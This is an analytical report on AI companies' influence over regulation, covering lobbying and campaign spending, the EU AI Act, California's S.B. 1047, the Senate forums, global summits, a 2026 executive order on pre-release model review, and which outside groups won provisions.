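Wei and colleagues held 17 online interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. Nobody they approached worked for a developer at the time. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

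| Channel | Interviews that named it | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Present AI policy as a race with China, or offer their own safety policies as a model for the law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Hold private meetings and dinners, and lobby through trade associations |
| Academia | 10 | Fund laboratories and supply computing power that universities can't afford |
| Control of information | 9 | Withhold details of training data while publicising favourable uses |
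| Status | 7 | Present the engineers who build AI as the only real experts |
| Media | 7 | Pay for sponsored articles and co-host events with news outlets |

These numbers show how many interviews a channel came up in, not how much it changed any law. The table may also have prompted people to name channels they wouldn't have thought of otherwise, and the researchers found some interviewees through referrals rather than at random. But the ranking is still useful for deciding which channels to investigate, especially since agenda-setting leaves little trace in a lobbying register.

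Companies can set the agenda by keeping the discussion technical. A former congressional staffer compared arguing with AI companies to arguing with the military about strategy, because in both cases the other side has far more statistics and can always produce new ones. A group that objects to the police using AI at all can contribute little to a debate about how to measure error rates.

Companies can gain influence through academia without anyone being dishonest. A company can fund a professor who already agrees with it, and that professor then has more students, publications and invitations to advise governments. Researchers who need a company's computers may also choose questions that the company finds useful. One interviewee recalled asking a group of strong critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large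 share had.

The experts disagreed about how much it mattered that staff move between government and industry. A top aide to Chuck Schumer left for a policy job at Microsoft, the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Companies have also helped pay for technical staff in congressional offices. The former staffer said that extra technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to support the most extreme regulation. That could be a sign of capture or of better-informed staff, depending on the regulation.

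Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American policy, though many worried about its influence. The researchers warn against drawing that conclusion. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, is more critical, as its subtitle's reference to "government complicity" suggests. The team looked through news articles about major AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, which compares the methods with those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News coverage can show that companies use these methods, but not what the law would have been without them.

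### Lobbying in Washington

AI companies are spending more on federal lobbying than ever. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million in that quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Financial Times figures cited in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* show that in the first half of the year OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, while Google and Microsoft stayed at their usual levels of about $6.5 million and $5 million.

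These are small sums for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more. They also cover every subject on which a company lobbies, and Meta lobbies on much besides AI. Nor do they show what a company is lobbying for, since Anthropic supports some rules and opposes others. A better sign of imbalance is who employs the lobbyists. Industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to a count by the consumer group Public Citizen that Wei and colleagues cite. In Brussels that year, senior European Commission officials held 77% of their registered meetings on AI with the industry.

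Research on lobbying in other policy areas gives some idea of how much companies could influence AI rules. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success, largely because the status quo is hard to change. That difficulty favours companies that want no law. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) that federal agencies tended to revise draft rules in the direction business commenters wanted. If both findings hold for AI, companies will have more influence over the details an agency fills in than their lobbying of Congress would suggest.

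### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Only four of the experts interviewed in early 2024 thought donations were already an important channel of influence, and a fifth expected them to become one. By September 2026, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the midterm elections, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The Center argues that money on this scale drowns out everyone else, but the donors wanted different things.

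Most of the money went through super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage (2026) sorts these super PACs into three camps in *The AI factions*.

| Groups | Main donors | Aim | Competitive races in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna ($25 million) | Light federal rules that override state laws | Lost all three it entered |
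| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to a related nonprofit); its chief executive and researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make the industry's money a liability for candidates | All 11 candidates they opposed lost |

By Gage's count, groups that favour regulation spent $44.4 million supporting or opposing candidates, and the industry's allies spent $27.9 million. Campaign spending therefore no longer matched what Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told POGO in October, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", though much of the pro-regulation money also came from a developer and its staff. Molly White, who tracks the industry's political spending, told WYSU (2026) that the fight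 "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic stipulated that its gifts could not pay for election campaigning. However, money for a group's other work can free its other donors' money for elections.

The largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, and groups that favour regulation spent between $15 million and $19 million to support him, depending on which groups one counts. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and, according to Fortune (2026), then promised to pursue the same AI agenda. The two candidates would probably vote the same way on AI.

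Win rates are a poor measure of what money can do, because a group can improve its record by giving to candidates who would have won anyway. Of the first 26 candidates backed by Leading the Future to face a primary, 25 won, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives an example from the cryptocurrency industry, whose main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Its largest bet on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost, according to The Next Web's *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (2026).

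The groups that wanted regulation can't claim much credit either. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and most of the 11 defeated targets were Republicans. The clearest comparison is Public First, which supported candidates from both parties with much the same aims. Its Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost, so a candidate's party evidently mattered far more than the group's support.

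Many of the advertisements didn't mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online campaigns. One praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that researchers also found most ads didn't mention AI in state elections, where Meta and Google supplied most of more than $20 million in AI money. Voters who saw these ads were not endorsing an AI policy, so the winners could not claim a mandate for one. The sponsors were more likely hoping that the legislators they supported would be grateful.

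Money can also influence legislators who never become targets, by frightening them. An expert told Wei and colleagues that when Horowitz's firm announced in 2023 that it would support candidates who opposed "misguided" regulation, many elected officials took this as a warning against regulating general-purpose AI at all. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor, told Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that he began donating because he feared that wealthy opponents would make candidates afraid to speak. Election results can't measure this effect. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects the industry's losses to make members of Congress less afraid. If fear was an important influence, more of them should now support strict bills.

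### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

In June 2023, TIME published documents that OpenAI had given to European officials the previous year. The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and some officials wanted general-purpose systems to count as high-risk too. In a September 2022 white paper, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. The company also asked officials to drop an amendment that would have covered systems whose text or images could pass for human work.

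The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out both the general classification and the amendment. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who reviewed the white paper for TIME. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites the white paper as an example of regulatory capture. But a white paper alone shows only that a company tried to influence a law.

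There are good reasons to think the text might have changed anyway. The Act sorts systems by what people use them for, and a general-purpose model has no single use. Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments. Parliament's text also introduced separate duties for the makers of such models, which OpenAI said it supported. The final Act of 2024 places its four safety duties on the makers of the most powerful models, and these duties fit frontier models better than the high-risk rules would have. However, makers of less powerful general-purpose models have little more than paperwork and copyright duties, so anyone mainly worried about everyday harms has more reason to think the public lost something.

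A second lobbying campaign came closer to removing the duties altogether. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for makers of general-purpose models. Cédric O, a former French minister who had co-founded the Paris start-up Mistral, was lobbying for an exemption that would have covered the company. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said the industry also sought a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher computing threshold for the strictest duties.

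The companies got only part of this. The binding duties survived, and the law exempted all but the most powerful open-source models from some of the paperwork. It is also hard to separate Mistral's influence from the French government's own wish for a national AI champion, since a government that wants its companies to grow may need little persuasion to agree with their lobbyists.

### California's S.B. 1047

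The campaign over S.B. 1047 is better documented, because companies wrote public letters about the bill while it was still changing. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Senator Wiener changed it, and legislators amended it three weeks later.

| Subject | Before the August amendments | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits by the attorney general | Possible for careless safety practices before any harm | Penalties only after actual harm or when there is an imminent threat |
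| Supervision | A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division | A nine-member board within an existing agency |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" that a model won't cause critical harm | "Reasonable care" to prevent it |
| Statements to the state | Under penalty of perjury | No penalty of perjury |
| People who modify someone else's model | Less clearly protected | Not treated as developers if they spend less than $10 million |

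Anthropic had asked for the first two changes. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The bill clearly moved towards a company's request, and given the timing, the request was probably part of the reason.

It is less clear that the amendments hurt the public. "Reasonable care" is a familiar standard that courts know how to apply, and protecting people who adapt a model helps small businesses. The narrower power to sue is a more serious loss, because a penalty after a catastrophe comes too late. Someone who valued the bill mainly for making developers careful in advance could reasonably call that amendment a small case of capture.

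The amendments didn't satisfy OpenAI, which wrote in August that such rules should come from Congress and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Some opponents also warned that developers might go to prison for failing to predict how people would misuse a model, though the perjury clause had covered only knowingly false statements to the state and was removed before the final vote. The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

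Newsom did not adopt OpenAI's main argument, writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give people a "false sense of security" about smaller ones. But a year later he signed S.B. 53, which also covers only the largest models, so narrow coverage was probably not his main reason for the veto. The important difference is that S.B. 53 required much less of developers, which suggests that the burden on the industry mattered more to him than he implied in his veto message.

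That still doesn't show that companies made the decision for him. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California had asked for a veto, and so had well-known academics such as Fei-Fei Li, who feared for university research and open-source software. California also depends heavily on technology companies for jobs and tax revenue, and a governor may legitimately care about both. The industry's campaign probably contributed to the veto. Whether the veto harmed the public depends on how well S.B. 1047 would have worked, which nobody has been able to observe.

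### The European code of practice

Independent experts led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI from September 2024, and nearly a thousand people and organisations took part. The Commission invited developers to extra workshops with these experts. In April 2025, two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave companies privileged access while most other participants had to rely on large online meetings and written comments.

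The Commission had an obvious reason to hold the workshops, since the developers would have to sign and follow the code. A voluntary code also gives companies power they don't have over a statute, because they can refuse to sign it. The drafters had to consider what companies would accept even when no company threatened to refuse.

The drafts changed in ways that worried civil society. The first listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory would have to assess. The third, in March 2025, made that assessment optional, while keeping cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of human control on the compulsory list. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this narrowed the law they had agreed. The final code of July 2025 partly reversed this by telling companies to look for risks to fundamental rights when they decide what else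 to assess.

Developers may have wanted that change, but the industry complained more loudly about other parts of the code. After the third draft, the trade association CCIA Europe, which represents Google, Meta and Amazon among others, objected to the copyright and transparency requirements and to compulsory outside risk assessment. The final text kept outside assessment, with exceptions. Meta then refused to sign, saying the code went far beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

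Other influences pushed in the same direction as the companies. Several experts who drafted the safety chapter had worked mainly on catastrophic risk, so they may have thought the shorter list was right. In the spring of 2025, the American government also pressed the Commission to drop or weaken the code. The case is good evidence that access was unequal, and some evidence that harms to fundamental rights lost priority during drafting. It is poor evidence that developers controlled the result, because a code written to suit them would probably have left out the outside assessments they disliked.

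### Whether large developers want rules that shut out rivals

In all three cases the worry was that companies had weakened a rule. The economist George Stigler described the opposite danger in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that established companies often seek strict regulation, with licensing the classic example, because it keeps competitors out. Wei and colleagues note that most commentators on AI mean this when they talk about capture.

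Sam Altman's request for licensing in 2023 made the suspicion reasonable, because OpenAI was ahead of its competitors and a licence requirement would have made it harder for them to catch up. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains why legislators might go along with such a plan. They know they lack expertise, so they turn to the people who have it, who work for the dominant companies.

The companies' actual requests fit the theory less well. In May 2023 OpenAI said that start-ups and open-source projects below a high level of capability should be exempt from licences and audits. A company trying to keep out small rivals would want a low threshold. Altman had turned against government approval by 2025, although that could also mean that OpenAI no longer thought a licence would protect it. The strongest evidence is that Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed S.B. 1047, even though they would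 have been among the few companies able to afford its requirements. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central regulator, acknowledges that technology companies have very rarely lobbied for rules that protect them from competition. It gives more weight to the risk that other groups, such as lawyers, teachers and doctors, might press a regulator to restrict AI that competes with them.

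Only three of the experts in the capture study raised the possibility that companies would use AI policy against competitors. One said that the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", since the cost of training already keeps nearly everyone out. Another thought that AI developers had no reason to protect their market because their products weren't yet commercially successful. That was a fair point in early 2024, but OpenAI and Anthropic now have a great deal to protect. Each is worth close to $1 trillion, according to the Campaign Legal Center.

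A rule can also help large companies that never asked for it. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). In the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used for European visitors by about 15%. They mostly dropped smaller suppliers, so the market became more concentrated and Google's share grew, even though Google had lobbied to soften the law. If incumbents gain from a rule, that is therefore only weak evidence that they were behind it, but it gives legislators a reason to check a rule's effect on competition whoever proposed it.

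Makers of open-source models have the most reason to worry about company influence on the rules. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor its use, fix faults or switch it off, but a company that publishes its model can't do this for copies people have downloaded. Rules that require monitoring or recall would therefore burden open-source developers more, even if legislators applied them equally to everyone. But a dangerous open model is also harder to control for the same reason, so a rule restricting it could benefit both the public and competitors such as OpenAI. Such a rule would be regulatory capture only if it went further than the danger justified.

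People who accuse large developers of seeking protection often have money at stake themselves. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that would rather avoid regulation, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of accusations that serve the accuser's interests. Leading the Future also argues that regulation entrenches incumbents, but Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, one of the largest incumbents, helped to pay for its campaign. It seems more likely that he expected OpenAI to do better under light rules than that he funded a campaign against his own company's interests.

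## Who has been consulted, and what it changed

A company that wants to influence a law can hire lobbyists or donate to campaigns without an invitation. Unions and rights groups have less money for either, so they depend more on officials choosing to consult them. Guest lists since 2023 show fairly well whom officials consulted, but it is much harder to find out whether the guests changed anything.

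### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

In 2023, Schumer and three other senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, held nine closed forums. They wanted guests from across the industry as well as researchers, unions and civil-rights leaders, and their roadmap lists everyone who took part. The places divide by employer roughly as follows.

| Affiliation | First forum | All nine forums |
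|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 16 | about 66 |
| Trade associations | 3 | 9 |
| Trade unions | 3 | 16 |
| Academics, think tanks, civil-rights and other groups, officials | 9 | about 83 |
| **Total places** | **31** | **174** |

A few guests, such as consultants, could go in more than one row, and five people attended twice. Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023) gives attendance at the first forum as only 22, apparently because several organisations brought a second person.

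Companies and their trade associations had 61% of the places at the first forum and about 39% at the other eight. But as the balance improved, senators' attendance fell. More than 65 senators came to the first forum, and only two besides the four hosts came to any part of the eighth. Their staff may have partly made up for this. Mike Capps, who runs a software company and spoke at the seventh forum, saw around 80 congressional staffers taking notes, according to *2023’s most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023).

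The mix of guests also depended on the subject. Union leaders had five of the 15 places at the forum on work but one of the 21 at the forum on national security, where civil-liberties groups had two. Companies at the national security forum urged the government to "make big bets on AI", and Matthew Biggs, the union president who attended, objected to spending billions on something unproven. Miller reports that the guests hardly discussed the dangers of buying more military AI.

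The fourth forum gave sixteen guests two hours, an average of at most seven and a half minutes each. Dominique Harrison, a racial-equity consultant, wanted to say more about discrimination in lending but didn't get another turn. People in the room told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, got a notable share of the time. Senator Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent", but Capps thought the privacy helped because senators weren't performing for television.

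The public record consists of written statements, short official summaries and guests' comments to reporters. It is enough to compare some of the guests' requests with the roadmap.

| Request | Roadmap |
|---|---|
| Everyone at the innovation forum wanted research funding at the levels a national commission had proposed | Adopted the commission's target of at least $32 billion a year |
| Public Knowledge wanted a national privacy law that limits data collection | Supported one |
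| The actors' union SAG-AFTRA wanted a federal right in a person's voice and likeness | Asked committees to consider whether a law was needed, consistent with free speech, which was the film studios' concern |
| National Nurses United wanted a legal right to bargain over AI, and wanted employers to prove that it was safe | Included neither, but encouraged retraining and consulting unions |

The privacy recommendation probably owes little to the forums, since a House committee had already passed a privacy bill with support from both parties. The nurses are the clearest example of guests whom senators heard without acting on their main requests.

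OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023 and took part in the first forum that September, but the roadmap didn't propose such an agency. In *Senate AI Working Group’s Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute welcomed the absence of a broad new regulator, licences and compulsory audits.

Kak and Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, called the forums a "stalling tactic" that diverted the momentum for regulation into a process the industry dominated. The forums did take up months when committees might have been drafting bills, but Congress had already failed to pass a national privacy law, so it might well have passed nothing on AI even without the forums.

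### From Bletchley to Delhi

Matt Clifford, who helped plan the British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, expected about 100 people, split roughly between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society. He said the venue was small and the organisers wanted a focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 46 academic and civil-society bodies, 40 companies and related organisations, 27 governments and seven international bodies.

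Those numbers overstate how well civil society was represented. Most of the 46 were universities and research institutes. The 46 also included the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi body that develops its own models, and the research arm of the developer Cohere. A few, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, campaign for people harmed by AI. The list includes no trade unions.

More than 100 organisations and individuals protested in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, two days before the summit. The TUC, Britain's main union federation, organised the letter with two digital-rights groups, and the signatories included union federations from the United States, Europe and elsewhere. They wrote that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI", and asked for an equal place in the discussion. Many already knew from their own members about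 the harms they listed, such as software that fires people.

Sunak had said a few days earlier that Britain would not rush to regulate something it did not fully understand, as Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* reports. He preferred to build up the government's own ability to test models, which was a reason to want technical experts at Bletchley. The venue's size was a reason to keep the guest list short, but it doesn't explain why none of the 120 places went to a union.

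Later summits were much larger, with more than 1,000 participants in Paris in February 2025 and 600,000 in Delhi a year later (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*). The Paris organisers made the future of work one of five themes. The protest over Bletchley may have contributed, but a French government could have chosen the subject without it. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* found agreement that Paris had made more room for competing views, though with no guarantee that they would prevail.

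Delhi was the first summit in the series that people could attend without an invitation. The Federal's *India AI Impact Summit 2026, Delhi* quotes an analysis of the summit's 793 public events, which found that government bodies helped organise about 40% of the sessions and multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35%. Civil-society groups had some events of their own. The Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* describes two days of them, which followed preparatory meetings on several continents.

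But the organisers did not let civil society attend on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and company executives were there, according to Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, spoke about this exclusion on a panel that the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session of the last day. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) calls engagement with civil society and affected communities "woefully absent".

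The summits also moved away from regulation as they grew. *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* (Sinha, 2026) traces a shift towards innovation and the use of AI that was visible in Paris and complete by Delhi. So more people could take part, but governments were less interested in making the rules that many participants had come to discuss.

### Executive Order 14409

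President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on early access to models left officials to decide how the voluntary review would work. It let them classify the tests that determine which models are covered, and had the director of the National Security Agency decide on each model.

Officials spent two months on the details of the framework. On 4 August the White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, and those present agreed to it. The administration did not plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the meeting as saying that only a handful of companies were in the room.

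Nolan pieced together the main terms from press reports and people who knew about the meeting:

- The framework covers closed models, which the developer keeps on its own servers, if they are state of the art and present a risk to national security. Officials had not clearly defined either condition.
- A developer may hand over a nearly finished model up to 30 days before release, and officials from several parts of the administration review it.
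- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's own employees have only limited use of it.
- Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework.

The limit on employees could be the most demanding of these terms, because companies often use a new model internally long before they sell it. But people outside the talks can't tell how strict the limit is. Accounts differ even on which models are covered. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that the review is only for models with the most advanced hacking abilities.

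Makers of open-weight models had mixed feelings about being left out of the review. Avoiding a process that might delay their releases could help them catch up with the leaders, but they feared that customers would prefer closed models that the government appeared to have approved. Some didn't know whether they could choose to submit a model.

Critics with very different views on regulation disliked the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling". Adam Thierer, who wants very little regulation, saw a "de facto licensing regime" forming in secret. Representative Lori Trahan, who wants compulsory oversight, said oversight belonged in a civilian agency where people could question it.

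On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other organisations sent Trump a letter. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, and included consumer groups and an association of voice actors. They asked the administration to publish the framework's standards, requirements and structure, but accepted that it might have to withhold some parts for national security.

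They gave three main reasons. The review could give officials the power to deny the public access to a model, so the public should know how officials would use that power. Rules that only the largest companies had seen could give those companies an advantage over smaller and open-source competitors. And Congress was considering laws on the same subject without having seen how the existing review worked.

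The government has a good reason to keep some of the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and a detailed test of hacking skills might help a hacker. This doesn't justify hiding the definition of a covered model or the names of the officials in charge. The signatories also asked only to read terms that the companies had already discussed and accepted, which is less than being consulted and the least anyone needs to object to those terms.

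The terms of the model review, which a few large companies accepted in private, could become the standard for everyone else. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes how a voluntary federal cybersecurity framework, issued in 2014, became compulsory for federal agencies three years later. Ohio and several other states then gave organisations that followed such standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches. But the Obama administration's attempt to turn its voluntary 2012 privacy principles into law failed. Industry and consumer advocates both attacked the draft bill, and nobody in Congress would sponsor it.

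### The White House roundtable

Twenty days after the letter, Trump had lunch at the White House with several members of his cabinet, Speaker Mike Johnson and a group of executives. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) names Jensen Huang, Mark Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei and Jeff Bezos among the guests, and Elon Musk appeared with Trump afterwards. It mentions no union, rights group or independent researcher, though it doesn't give a full guest list. Trump answered "Because they're outstanding people" when reporters asked him why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves.

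The White House published the accord later that day. The companies had settled its four steps before Trump promised to consult consumer, religious and public-interest groups, so the groups could only influence how the companies carried out those steps.

Elected legislators who wanted binding rules had little influence that day either. Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board, which would set enforceable standards and get access to new models at least 45 days before release. He used a procedure that any single senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected. Cruz wanted a role for independent judges and said that Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

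### Provisions that outside groups won

A claim that an outside group changed a rule needs the same kind of evidence as a claim that a company captured a regulator, including some reason to think that the text wouldn't have changed anyway. Officials may invite groups whose requests they already favour, and groups have an incentive to publicise their victories. No study of these meetings compares similar groups that did and didn't take part, so individual cases are the best evidence available.

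The strongest case is a labour contract. In the spring of 2023 the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, asked the Hollywood studios to restrict AI. By the union's account, they refused and offered annual meetings to discuss new technology. The writers went on strike in May, and 148 days later they had a contract with the following terms:

- AI can't count as the writer of a script, so a studio can't use it to reduce a human writer's credit.
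- A studio can't require a writer to use AI.
- A studio must tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material to work on.

The studios' first offer is a good indication of what they would have given the writers without a strike. It also makes unusually clear how discussing AI in a meeting differs from having a rule about it. The evidence is imperfect because the strike was also about pay and staffing, and actors joined the picket lines in July. The union also failed to get a ban on training AI with its members' scripts, and settled for a clause reserving its right to object.

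Meredith Stiehm, a president of the Guild, attended Schumer's first forum during that strike. Two weeks later, the Guild won enforceable limits on the studios' use of AI, but the roadmap that came out of the forums was not binding. The writers could withhold work the studios needed, which gave them leverage that attending a forum could not. Most rights groups have nothing similar to withhold. The Guild's contract also binds studios rather than AI developers.

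However, a contract can lead to a law. The actors won control over digital copies of themselves in their own 2023 contract. Their union then sponsored a California law, signed in September 2024, that makes vague contract terms about such copies unenforceable if the performer had no lawyer or union to negotiate them.

The history of whistleblower protection is less clear. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the freedom to warn the public about AI without retaliation. S.B. 53, which California enacted the next year, protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. Advocacy groups including Encode sponsored the bill. But the unsuccessful S.B. 1047 contained similar protection before the letter came out, so the idea can't have come from the letter. The letter may have helped the protection survive when legislators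 dropped heavier duties. The final law covers fewer people than S.B. 1047, which would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers.

Rights groups' requests are easier to trace in the EU's AI Act. In November 2021 more than 100 organisations asked that those who use high-risk AI be required to assess its effects on people's fundamental rights. The European Commission's draft had no such requirement. The European Parliament added one in 2023, and the final Act kept a narrower version that applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring and some insurance decisions. It doesn't cover an ordinary private employer that uses AI to screen job applicants. The changes brought the Act closer to what the groups wanted, but many academics and members of the Parliament wanted the same thing.

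Outsiders may find it easier to stop a proposal than to write one. Unions, children's advocates and musicians all opposed a 2025 proposal to suspend state AI laws for ten years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. Many others opposed it too, including 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, so nobody can say how much the unions, advocates and musicians contributed to its defeat.

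California's unions nearly won a law on automated decisions at work that same year. The state's union federation sponsored S.B. 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire someone. Both houses passed it, but two weeks after signing S.B. 53, Governor Newsom vetoed S.B. 7, objecting that its rules on notifying workers would cover even harmless tools. The unions failed to get a law even though they had helped shape the bill and persuaded a majority of legislators, which is far more than most forum participants can expect to do.

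### Consultation for show and unequal means

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, described how officials use consultation for show. She ranked forms of participation by how much power they give people, and placed consultation in the middle, under tokenism, because people can speak but have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say.

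Even sincere officials can run a consultation of this kind, so it is more useful to look at what they have to do with the answers. When an American agency proposes a binding regulation, it normally has to publish the text, invite comments and respond to the significant ones, and a court can strike down the regulation if it doesn't. The senators had no such duty after the forums, and neither did the governments that ran the summits. The nurses' union therefore could not make the senators explain why they had left out its requests.

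The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* calls the channels for public participation in the summits "often box-checking" and asks whether civil society should attend at all. Campaigners have limited time, which may be better spent on a local fight over a data centre. But a group that stays away loses the chance to contradict what executives tell ministers, and officials can still say they invited it.

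Even a sincere consultation favours participants who can follow it up. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $64 million on federal lobbying in 2023, the year of the forums, according to Friends of the Earth. Their employees could keep talking to Senate staff for months afterwards. Timing and travel costs can also make international summits harder to attend. Alanoca and Okolo point out that the Delhi summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, and that the next will be in Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities.

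The EU's 2024 directive on platform work deals directly with part of this problem. It covers people who find jobs through apps, such as delivery riders. A human must make any decision to suspend or dismiss them. Before a platform introduces or substantially changes the software that manages its workers, it has to consult them or their representatives, who can bring in an expert of their choice. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's reasonable costs. The Commission consulted unions and employers before it proposed the directive, as the EU's treaties require for laws on working conditions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, so it will be some time before anyone can tell whether paying for the experts gives workers more influence.

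## What the enacted laws add to company promises

By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had enacted laws on frontier AI. Developers had already promised much of what these laws require, in their own policies or at the Seoul summit. How much the laws add depends on what each one requires, who enforces it and how large the fine is.

### Nine frameworks compared

All nine texts in the CSIS comparison call for developers to publish a safety framework, assess the risks of their models and take steps to reduce them. All but Anthropic's proposal also call for securing model weights against theft, and all but New York's RAISE Act and the Seoul commitments include protections for whistleblowers.

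The texts differ more on which models to cover. Most of the American bills use a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, taken from President Biden's 2023 order. The EU applies its strictest duties from 10²⁵, a tenth of that. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that in May 2026 three models were above the American threshold (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen were between the two thresholds. On those figures, the European duties reached about six times as many models.

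The figures are rough because developers rarely publish how much computing they use. They still suggest a weakness in the American definition, since a company that learns to train more efficiently could build a very capable model below the computing threshold. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

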